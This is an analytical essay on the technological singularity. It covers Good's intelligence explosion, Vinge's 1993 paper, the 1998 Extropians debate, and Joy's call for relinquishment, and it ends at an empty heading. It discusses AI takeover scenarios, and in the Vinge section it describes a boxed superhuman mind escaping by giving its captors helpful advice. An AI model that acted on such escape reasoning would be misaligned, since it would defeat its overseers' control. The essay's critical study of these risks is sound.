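# The technological singularity in public debate: the argument that enhancement technology could bring runaway or catastrophic change

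## What the singularity argument claims

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which technical change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. The argument is that human intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce something more intelligent than humans, that intelligence will produce better technology, including better minds. The pace of change will then no longer depend on human brains. The greater intelligence might be a machine, or a person with altered genes or a brain implant, so the idea belongs to the debate on human enhancement as much as to the history of computing.

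People have drawn opposite lessons from the singularity argument. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as a warning about the end of the human era, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts that humans will merge with machines by 2045, presents the change as welcome.

### Human enhancement and the quarrel over it

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics, implants or other technology to improve human abilities for purposes other than treating illness. A pill that slowed memory loss would be a treatment for a patient with dementia, but an enhancement for a healthy student who took it to remember more of her textbook. *The ethics of human enhancement*, a 2015 review article, defines therapy as restoring a function to what is normal for the species, and enhancement as augmenting a capacity that is already within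 the normal range.

The line between treatment and enhancement is blurry in practice. The German bioethics reference centre DRZE points out that on a broad reading even coffee counts as enhancement, and Moseley and Juengst (2025) mention eyeglasses and music lessons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Human Enhancement*. An older edition of that entry restricts the term to biomedical interventions and notes that developers of even the most outlandish enhancement can nearly always point to some medical use that justifies researching and selling it. A government that wanted the treatments without the enhancements would therefore have to police how people use a technology that already exists.

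Transhumanism is the movement which holds that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written several of its standard texts. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) writes that most thinking about the future assumes that wealth, tools and culture will change while human nature stays the same, and that transhumanists drop this assumption. A typical aim is to end ageing, which Bostrom (2014) includes in the formal definition of the movement in *Introduction—The Transhumanist FAQ*, along with greatly enhancing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Success on that scale would produce posthumans, beings whose abilities so exceed present human ones that they may no longer count as human. The definition also makes studying the dangers of these technologies part of transhumanism.

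Bioconservatives, on the other side, oppose enhancement as a threat to human nature, dignity or equality. The 2015 review cites one of them, the philosopher Michael Sandel, among the writers for whom enhancement falls outside medicine and needs its own justification. Other critics call enhancement dehumanizing, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of whether they fear losing membership of a biological species or the standing of a subject who has rights and deserves respect. Many writers take a position between the two camps, accepting enhancement in principle but worrying about autonomy or fair distribution. Savulescu and Bostrom, in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, still feared that the dispute would become an ideological tug-of-war.

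People can argue for or against an enhancement such as a memory pill without supposing that it leads to anything further. The singularity becomes relevant when people propose to enhance the ability to create new technology.

### A conversation and a paper

The word "singularity" was used about technological change before the argument itself was developed. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that "some essential singularity in the history of the race" seemed to lie ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does at zero. Near an *essential* singularity, the function's values do not settle towards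 anything, not even infinity. The metaphor therefore implies that past some date, the course of history so far is no guide to what comes next.

The sentence is thin support for the claims later writers have based on it. Ulam paraphrases one conversation, does not make clear which of the two men used the word, and does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Vinge noticed the absence of machine intelligence and thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's own essay for Fortune magazine, *Can We Survive Technology?*, fits that reading, since it describes a crisis of technical progress in a world too small and too badly organized for it. Writers have repeated the sentence anyway. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out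 an article that printed it as von Neumann's own words from 1958, a year after his death.

The argument came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

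Good (1962) had already sketched the idea. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach the level of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. Its builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good's sentence about the last invention ends with a condition that is often omitted, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation before this clause, while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains about the omission in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI. He is right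 that it matters, because without the clause Good appears to claim that people will no longer need to invent anything, whether or not the machine cooperates. The condition is also somewhat circular, since Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and if it were not already docile, nobody would know how to make it so.

Good did not assume that an intelligence explosion would end well. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once machines design machines, the result may be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper nonetheless opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He later changed his mind about this. Barrat reports that in a 1998 biographical note, written for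 an award ceremony but not read out there, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good does not withdraw the idea of the explosion itself.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In a short essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

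According to the *accelerating change* view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much the coming decades will change. In the strong form of this view, the acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves that can be used to predict when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky associated Kurzweil with this view.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits. The loop need not start with machines. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

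He called the *limit to prediction* the event horizon and credited it to Vinge. Its core claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from ours. Its strong form adds that you cannot predict what such a mind would do unless you are at least as smart. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who holds the strong form of accelerating change extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, even though smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. But if there is an intelligence explosion, growth should speed up sharply once faster minds start to design the chips, and the figure for 2099 is far too low. And if nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do,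 there is no point in giving a figure for 2099 at all. So evidence for smooth growth in computing power supports the accelerating change version of the singularity but fits poorly with the other two.

Yudkowsky also described, with some exasperation, a fourth meaning that he called "apocalyptism". It is the impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that a group of nerds expects something huge and unspecified to happen. This meaning is easy to mock because it contains no premises, but mocking it does not refute the other three.

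### The argument in five steps

Good passed from "could design even better machines" to an explosion with the single word "unquestionably". A good deal has to be true for that to work, and more again before the explosion is a catastrophe. Spelled out, the full argument runs:

1. People can make greater-than-human intelligence, by building machines or by enhancing humans.
2. That intelligence can improve its successors.
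3. The returns do not shrink too fast, so the improvements keep coming.
4. The result escapes human understanding or control.
5. The outcome is catastrophic, or destroys something of great value.

Steps 1 to 3 are about fact. Step 4 is about power, meaning who can still stop whom, and step 5 is partly about value. Assessing the steps separately is useful because each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole argument. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

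The main objection Good faced to building greater-than-human intelligence was economic. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. As Barrat quotes the exchange, Good answered that if such a machine were possible at all, one built at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. The factor of two looks like a guess. Good was also wrong about the date, since by Chalmers's account he expected the machine by 2000. The missed date is weak evidence about whether such a machine is possible, but it is a reason to trust the next predicted date less.

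Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, from the late 1940s, anticipates the claim about successors more closely than the remark in the obituary does. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) goes back to this theory. Von Neumann held that an automaton below a critical size of "complication" can build only automata simpler than itself, while one above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive. He never defined complication precisely. The paper also adopts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a system that gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, which brings diminishing returns, and one that gets better at improving, which is the only kind that produces Good's loop.

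The argument depends on whether each improvement leads to large enough further improvements, which people often overlook. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total gain that approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. Each successor is better than the last, but there is no explosion. If each improvement instead makes possible one at least as large, only physical limits cap the total. We can use growth equations to calculate how fast that growth would be, but finding out which case holds in the real world requires measurement.

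Zhang and colleagues find that most self-improvement loops in today's language models, the AI systems that generate text, level off quickly. In one well-known method, where a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, the gains stop after a few rounds. This is evidence against the strong claim for those loops, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory where AI systems help engineers build the next model, because that loop is larger and includes outside checks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, which run through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and the factory loop has the longest. Returns could hold up in one of these loops and fail in another.

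Turing was already saying in 1951, as *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records, that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. But the phrase "understanding or control" covers two separate things. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could still switch it off. The argument therefore has to show that people who cannot predict a machine would also lose the power to control it, which does not follow by definition from the machine's greater intelligence. Good acknowledged this in his proviso. People could also lose control without any explosion, to a capable system that had stopped improving long before. Refuting step 3 therefore refutes the runaway process but does not show that people are safe.

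The remaining question is whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. Nearly everyone would call extermination one, so the dispute there is over whether it would happen. With other outcomes, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the result is bad. For example, parents might freely choose enhancements over several generations until no one resembles a present-day human, with nobody killed or coerced along the way. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls human nature a half-baked beginning, and on that view such a future could be a success. A bioconservative could agree that these descendants are healthy and clever and still hold that something of great value has been lost.

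## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the end of the human era

Vinge first wrote about the singularity partly as a problem for novelists like himself. He recalled using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short column in Omni magazine, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first printed piece on the subject. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, quotes his prediction that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between for the world to remain intelligible.

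Ten years later, Vinge expanded the column into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the abstract, he claims that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human mind.

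Brain-computer links and biological improvement are forms of human enhancement. The network route is partly one too, because Vinge includes the networks' users. He calls work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and says little about biology beyond listing it.

Vinge also treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it seems because the routes are not independent. He says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in comments he added in 2003 he says that biology depends on it indirectly. If each route had a 30% chance of success and the four were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76%. Because stalled hardware would hold back all four, the chance would be lower than that.

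### Why the change would be fast

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that change would be rapid. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a variation is tested only by whether the animals carrying it survive. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and would create more intelligent successors on an even shorter timescale, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

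In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's reasoning for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate followed for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a transhumanist forum.

The transhumanist philosopher Max More objected that thinking is only one part of progress. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for results and work with slower people and institutions. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of patient trials, a mind that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. He expected progress to surge over years or decades, without a sudden break.

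Hanson doubted that smarter minds would improve themselves at an increasing rate, because people make the easiest improvements first and later ones get harder. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century without accelerating, and decades of better design software had not sped up Moore's law. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still contribute too little to show an effect. He suggested that this could change once total computing power dwarfed that of human brains (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at the same rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

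Finney's point is fair, because Hanson's trends all come from a world in which humans do the designing. Those trends therefore can't rule out a runaway, but Finney's point isn't a reason to expect one. Hanson's model of economic history, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), put a possible shift to a much faster mode of growth about 150 years away.

### Why nobody could stop it

Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

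This argument is most convincing for the early steps, which are profitable and look harmless. It is weaker for the last step, because a government that expected to lose control of its machine would gain nothing by building it first. A government would continue only if it doubted the danger or feared its rival's machine more than its own. Vinge came close to describing this in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the paper with his comments from 2003, where he imagines two states racing towards superhuman power, with decades' worth of espionage squeezed into the last few hours and all human judgment surrendered.

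Vinge was also wary of the appeal of claims of inevitability. In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was good and practically unavoidable. Vinge admitted he wanted to agree, but noted that many of the most successful ideologies have combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

Vinge doubted that people could keep superhuman machines confined if they could not prevent them. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed physical confinement or built-in rules so that people could examine a machine's results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly, so that each minute for the captors is nearly two years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer the captors helpful advice that would also lead to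 the prisoner's freedom.

The thought experiment shows that the prisoner has plenty of time to look for a way out, but not that one exists. The stronger argument is that the captors built the machine to get its advice, so they cannot cut the link without losing that advice. Vinge thought rules had a similar drawback. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

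Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility", but he gave no probability for it and did not describe how it would happen. He took it seriously because of another analogy, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He thought an even scarier outcome might be a world in which minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger minds, some of them used only to process signals. The comparison with animals shows that cleverer creatures can treat others terribly, but people also keep pets and protect whales, so a good deal depends on what the superhuman mind wants.

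### Intelligence amplification as the safer route

Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a machine mind, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and developing software to help a group of colleagues work as a kind of combined organism. A direct link to the brain could be useful to stroke patients at only 100 bits per second. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding such a channel to a fully developed brain without using up an existing one looked harder still. He therefore proposed experiments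 on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection already in place.

Vinge had hoped to show that this route was safer as well as easier. It might be safer because people would take part in the change themselves. In the best future he could imagine, humans become their own successors, and "whatever injustice occurs would be tempered by our knowledge of our roots". An enhanced person would start with human memories and attachments, which a machine's builders would have to find some way to supply. Looking back over his proposals, however, Vinge was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options, not that they were safer.

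One of his doubts came from an informal reviewer, who said that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". The other was that evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". The same human inheritance also makes enhancement look safe, because we know roughly what range of motives people have, from generosity to a taste for domination, while a machine's motives could be better or much worse. But this is an argument for enhancement only if someone can influence which people get it first, and Vinge offered no plan for that.

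Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher who took part in the 1998 discussion, thought the worry about an elite overlooked how quickly technologies spread. Mobile phones in Sweden had gone from a luxury to commonplace in about a decade. If genetic enhancements spread faster than human generations pass, he argued, a permanent upper class would have no time to form. But phones did not help their first owners invent the next phone. If an enhancement does help its first users develop the next one, they could stay ahead even while everyone else catches up with the last. Vinge partly agreed. He expected geography to matter less, but thought a "third world" might end up scattered across the globe, perhaps city block by city block.

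Vinge was more hopeful in later years. In *time will tell*, an interview for 3:AM, he said that humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement, and that he found both intelligence amplification and the Internet route very attractive.

### Whether anything can be predicted

The boldest claim associated with Vinge is that people can know nothing about what lies past the singularity. He said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in a remark quoted by the technology writer Kevin Kelly and reproduced in an Elon University profile. But in the 1993 paper he had predicted that, after the singularity, superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

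Vinge liked to say that we would understand superhuman minds as poorly as a goldfish understands us. Hanson thought the comparison failed because a goldfish cannot grasp abstract ideas at all, whereas humans have general language and can understand almost anything in outline, given enough explanation. Finney argued that a creature can predict the part of a superior being's behaviour that matters to it without understanding the rest. A butterfly understands nothing of human society, but it flies away from people, and fleas and cockroaches live off us very successfully.

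The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only requires judging some futures more probable than others, not being certain. The laws of physics already rule out some futures, such as those with signals that travel faster than light. We may learn little about politics or daily life from these limits, but they are enough to refute the claim that we can know nothing about the future.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He also described a superhuman mind that would be fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast unconscious processing. He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In the post *Singularity* (1998), Hanson accepted this wording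 and turned to timing.

The retreat matters because nobody can warn of catastrophe if the future is totally unpredictable. If we knew nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no more reason to expect extinction than paradise, and no way to tell whether any precaution made things better or worse. Nick Bostrom raised this problem in the discussion, and thought the claim of unpredictability tended to create a mental block.

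Someone might answer that human life needs narrow conditions, so any enormous, random change would probably be fatal. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the prediction that superhuman minds would greatly change our physical surroundings and would not take care to keep us alive.

A more limited kind of unpredictability fits the warning better. A novice who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee how a superhuman mind would get what it wanted, yet still expect it to succeed. The warning then depends on whether that mind's aims would conflict with ours. Bostrom thought this was partly knowable, since a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Someone who thinks such a mistake is likely has a reason to be afraid, but that reason depends on how hard it is to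 give a machine the right aims, a question Vinge's 1993 paper hardly discusses.

Vinge never quite resolved the tension. In a 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he was closer than most people to the view that we cannot see past the event horizon, but that if the transition took years, what people did would matter to the outcome.

### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

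Vinge gave dates for his forecast because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", and in 2003 he still found the range reasonable. The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whatever its consequences.

Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought machines were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which gives 2002 to 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which would have left machines short by a factor of up to ten billion. If hardware power doubled every two years, closing the smaller gap would take about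 20 years and the larger one about 66, so the disagreement about neurons could move the date by nearly half a century.

Vinge later decided that software was the bigger obstacle. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, though he admitted that he had not defined effectiveness. If the rule were true and hardware power doubled every two years, this maximum would rise by only a fixed amount every two years. Software would still eventually pass the human level if hardware kept improving, but there would be no runaway.

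In September 1998 Vinge ranked the possibilities on the Extropians list. He put a very sudden transition first and no singularity, because of software complexity, second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gradual merging of humanity and its technology into one compound creature.

Vinge also wrote that if engineers turned to non-deterministic, biological methods to build their largest systems, the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. This was a good guess, since engineers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. But this change indicates only the direction of development, so it cannot be used to judge whether 2030 is the right date.

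As of December 2026, the forecast has four years left. The abstract's simpler deadline, "within thirty years," passed in 2023. Some people already claim that the singularity has begun, and whether they are right depends heavily on the test used.

A loose definition of "superhuman" would make the forecast worthless. If a clever person with a computer counts, Vinge's remark about intelligence tests implies that the event had already happened by 1993, before the range he had forecast. Damien Sullivan argued on the Extropians list that companies already qualify, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Hanson eventually gave up trying to define the concept and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

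A fairer test is whether, by the end of 2030, a machine or an enhanced person clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including designing its own successors. If people are still doing the hardest parts of that work in 2031, the forecast will have failed, though Vinge said only that this would surprise him. A sudden transition would be easy to judge, and Vinge told Gizmodo that the singularity would be "very obvious" when it happened. A slow transition might not be obvious, and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he allowed that people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended.

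Vinge's claim that the human era would end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence arrives should be tested separately from his predicted date for that arrival. If superhuman intelligence arrives by 2030 and people are still running their own affairs decades later, the claim will have been wrong even though he predicted the date correctly.

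## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the 2003 nanotechnology law

Vinge doubted that anyone could stop the technologies he warned about. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that people should give some of them up anyway. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in Wired, a magazine that had championed the digital industry for most of a decade. His remedy was relinquishment, or deliberately giving up research into a technology because it is too dangerous. Within three years a committee of the US Congress was discussing his fears, and the nanotechnology law followed in 2003.

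### Why Joy thought the danger was new

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules). He compared them with nuclear weapons, which required rare materials and secret information and which governments built in their own laboratories. Joy thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely, so a small group or even one person might use them to kill on a huge scale. Companies were also developing them for profit, which made it hard to keep the work inside a national laboratory.

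Joy worried most about self-replication, because an engineered germ can make more germs, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had imagined a tiny machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. The copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they had enough raw materials, but Drexler noted that they would run out long before then. "Grey goo" is the nickname for a scenario in which such machines feed on living things and consume the biosphere.

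Self-replication differs from the feedback loop in Good's argument because the copies are no more intelligent than the original. A plague or a grey goo disaster could therefore happen without any greater-than-human intelligence.

The contrast with nuclear weapons also fits genetic engineering well but robots badly. Living things already replicate, and the equipment for engineering them is comparatively cheap. A robot that copied itself would have to make computer chips, which requires some of the most elaborate factories in the world.

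### Misuse and replacement

Joy warned of two largely unrelated dangers. One is that a few people misuse a technology or release something by accident. His example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, creates and spreads a disease that kills selectively. Such a biologist wouldn't need to be smarter than today's scientists, and the danger would remain even if computers never improved again.

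The other danger is that machines replace humanity. Joy traced this fear to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book that described people merging with robots. The passage that disturbed Joy most turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. People would leave more and more decisions to them, until society became too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control instead, it would no longer need anyone else's labour and could do what it liked with the rest of humanity.

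Joy found a similar prospect in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robotic industries would do the same to people by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He added that governments could tax those industries and support people in high style, perhaps for a long time.

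Only the replacement of people by machines requires anything like a singularity, and even that could happen without an intelligence explosion. In Kaczynski's story, people lose control by becoming dependent on capable machines. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whom Joy consulted, said that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. He may have been right, but people could also get used to depending on machines, so gradual change would not rule out the loss of control that Kaczynski described.

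Joy's case that such machines were coming is weaker. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, a doubling about every 18 months for thirty years, and he thought this would make an intelligent robot possible. Yet he admitted that in all his work on software and microprocessors, he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Faster hardware does not provide the software such a machine would need, an obstacle that Vinge also came to emphasize. Joy's experience of fragile software better supports his other worry, that anyone who did build an intelligent machine would probably make serious mistakes.

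### Relinquishment, defence and the order of inventions

Joy settled on relinquishment after ruling out the alternatives. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy pointed out that it could attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against the other technologies would be just as dangerous to develop and would not be ready in time.

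Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that creating such weapons took enormous effort, but terrorists and hostile states could easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies and computer networks, which would mean some loss of privacy, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations.

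The 1972 convention is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. The treaty may well have kept other countries from starting such programmes, but when a technology lets one small group kill millions, a ban is adequate only if almost nobody breaks it.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked society's ability to restrain technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision, of following a technology's path as though nothing else could affect it. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but accidents, protests, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the industry. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown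 and Duguid, 2001), they noted that experts in 1974 were still predicting about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. By then the country had only about 100. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until consumers and governments turned against it.

Companies had to sell nuclear power and modified crops, and customers, neighbours and regulators could refuse them. People can't refuse a plague in the same way, so these examples are more relevant to robots, which companies would have to bring to market, than to misuse by a few people working in secret. Even robots become harder to refuse once people depend on them, as Kaczynski's passage suggests.

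Brown and Duguid also argued that warnings can help prevent what they predict. Malthus predicted that a growing population would starve, and in their view he helped prevent that famine by warning of it. If so, a warning that turns out to be wrong may still have been worth giving. They dismissed the threat from robots partly because machines could not learn in any significant way and were nowhere near the language skills of a five-year-old. Engineers have since built machines that learn and converse fluently, so anyone who wants to defend Brown and Duguid's optimism now has to rely on their social argument.

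Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy was narrower than their public roles suggested. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, said that he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and disagreed only with his solution. He thought that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up nearly all technology, because hundreds of separate lines of research led to it. Only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, he argued, and dangerous work would continue underground while responsible scientists stopped developing defences. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would ban particular applications, such as machines able to replicate in the natural environment, and allow other research in the field to continue.

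Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence could work. People had feared that self-replicating software would destroy computer networks, but antivirus programs had kept it to a nuisance. When both men testified to Congress in 2003, the political theorist Langdon Winner objected that computer viruses stay within computer systems, whereas nanotechnology might enter our bodies and the biosphere. The difference is important because defenders of computers learn from successful attacks and can restore lost files from a backup. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. They probably would, but that would help only if the first attack left them enough time to respond.

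In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably be violated. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a little cheating does little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if it involved a nanomachine that replicates in the wild. As a middle course between banning technologies and racing to build them, he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. Someone worried about engineered plagues, for example, might fund vaccines and disease monitoring now and try to delay cheap tools for building viruses.

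The proposal requires less of governments than Joy's does, because even a short delay helps if the defence arrives during it. But someone still has to know in advance which inventions are protective. Vaccine research can also teach people how to make a virus more dangerous, and Joy objected to Drexler's immune system because a strong enough defence is another weapon. Bostrom's preferred order of inventions is also disputable, and would be unlikely to reassure Joy. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

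### What became of grey goo

Researchers soon raised physical objections to grey goo. Joy had quoted Drexler's warning that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, answered in 2000 that machines tearing apart living matter on that scale would give off a lot of heat. He calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish, and that faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley went further, arguing that no machine could build things by moving individual atoms into place, because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler rejected this as a caricature of his proposal, and they never resolved the dispute.

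Drexler changed his mind about the need for self-replicating machines. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that a nanotechnology industry could use fixed factories that were unable to move or feed on natural materials. Nobody would need free-living replicators, and they thought governments could and should prohibit them. A determined person might still build one, but it would be very difficult and bring little gain. They were more worried that countries would use nanotechnology to make weapons and start an arms race.

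This contradicted Kurzweil, who had told Congress a year earlier that self-replication was necessary to make anything large. It also removed the most likely route to an accident, since a factory fixed in place cannot escape and replicate. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020. His fear of engineered disease did not depend on that breakthrough.

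### The fear reaches Congress

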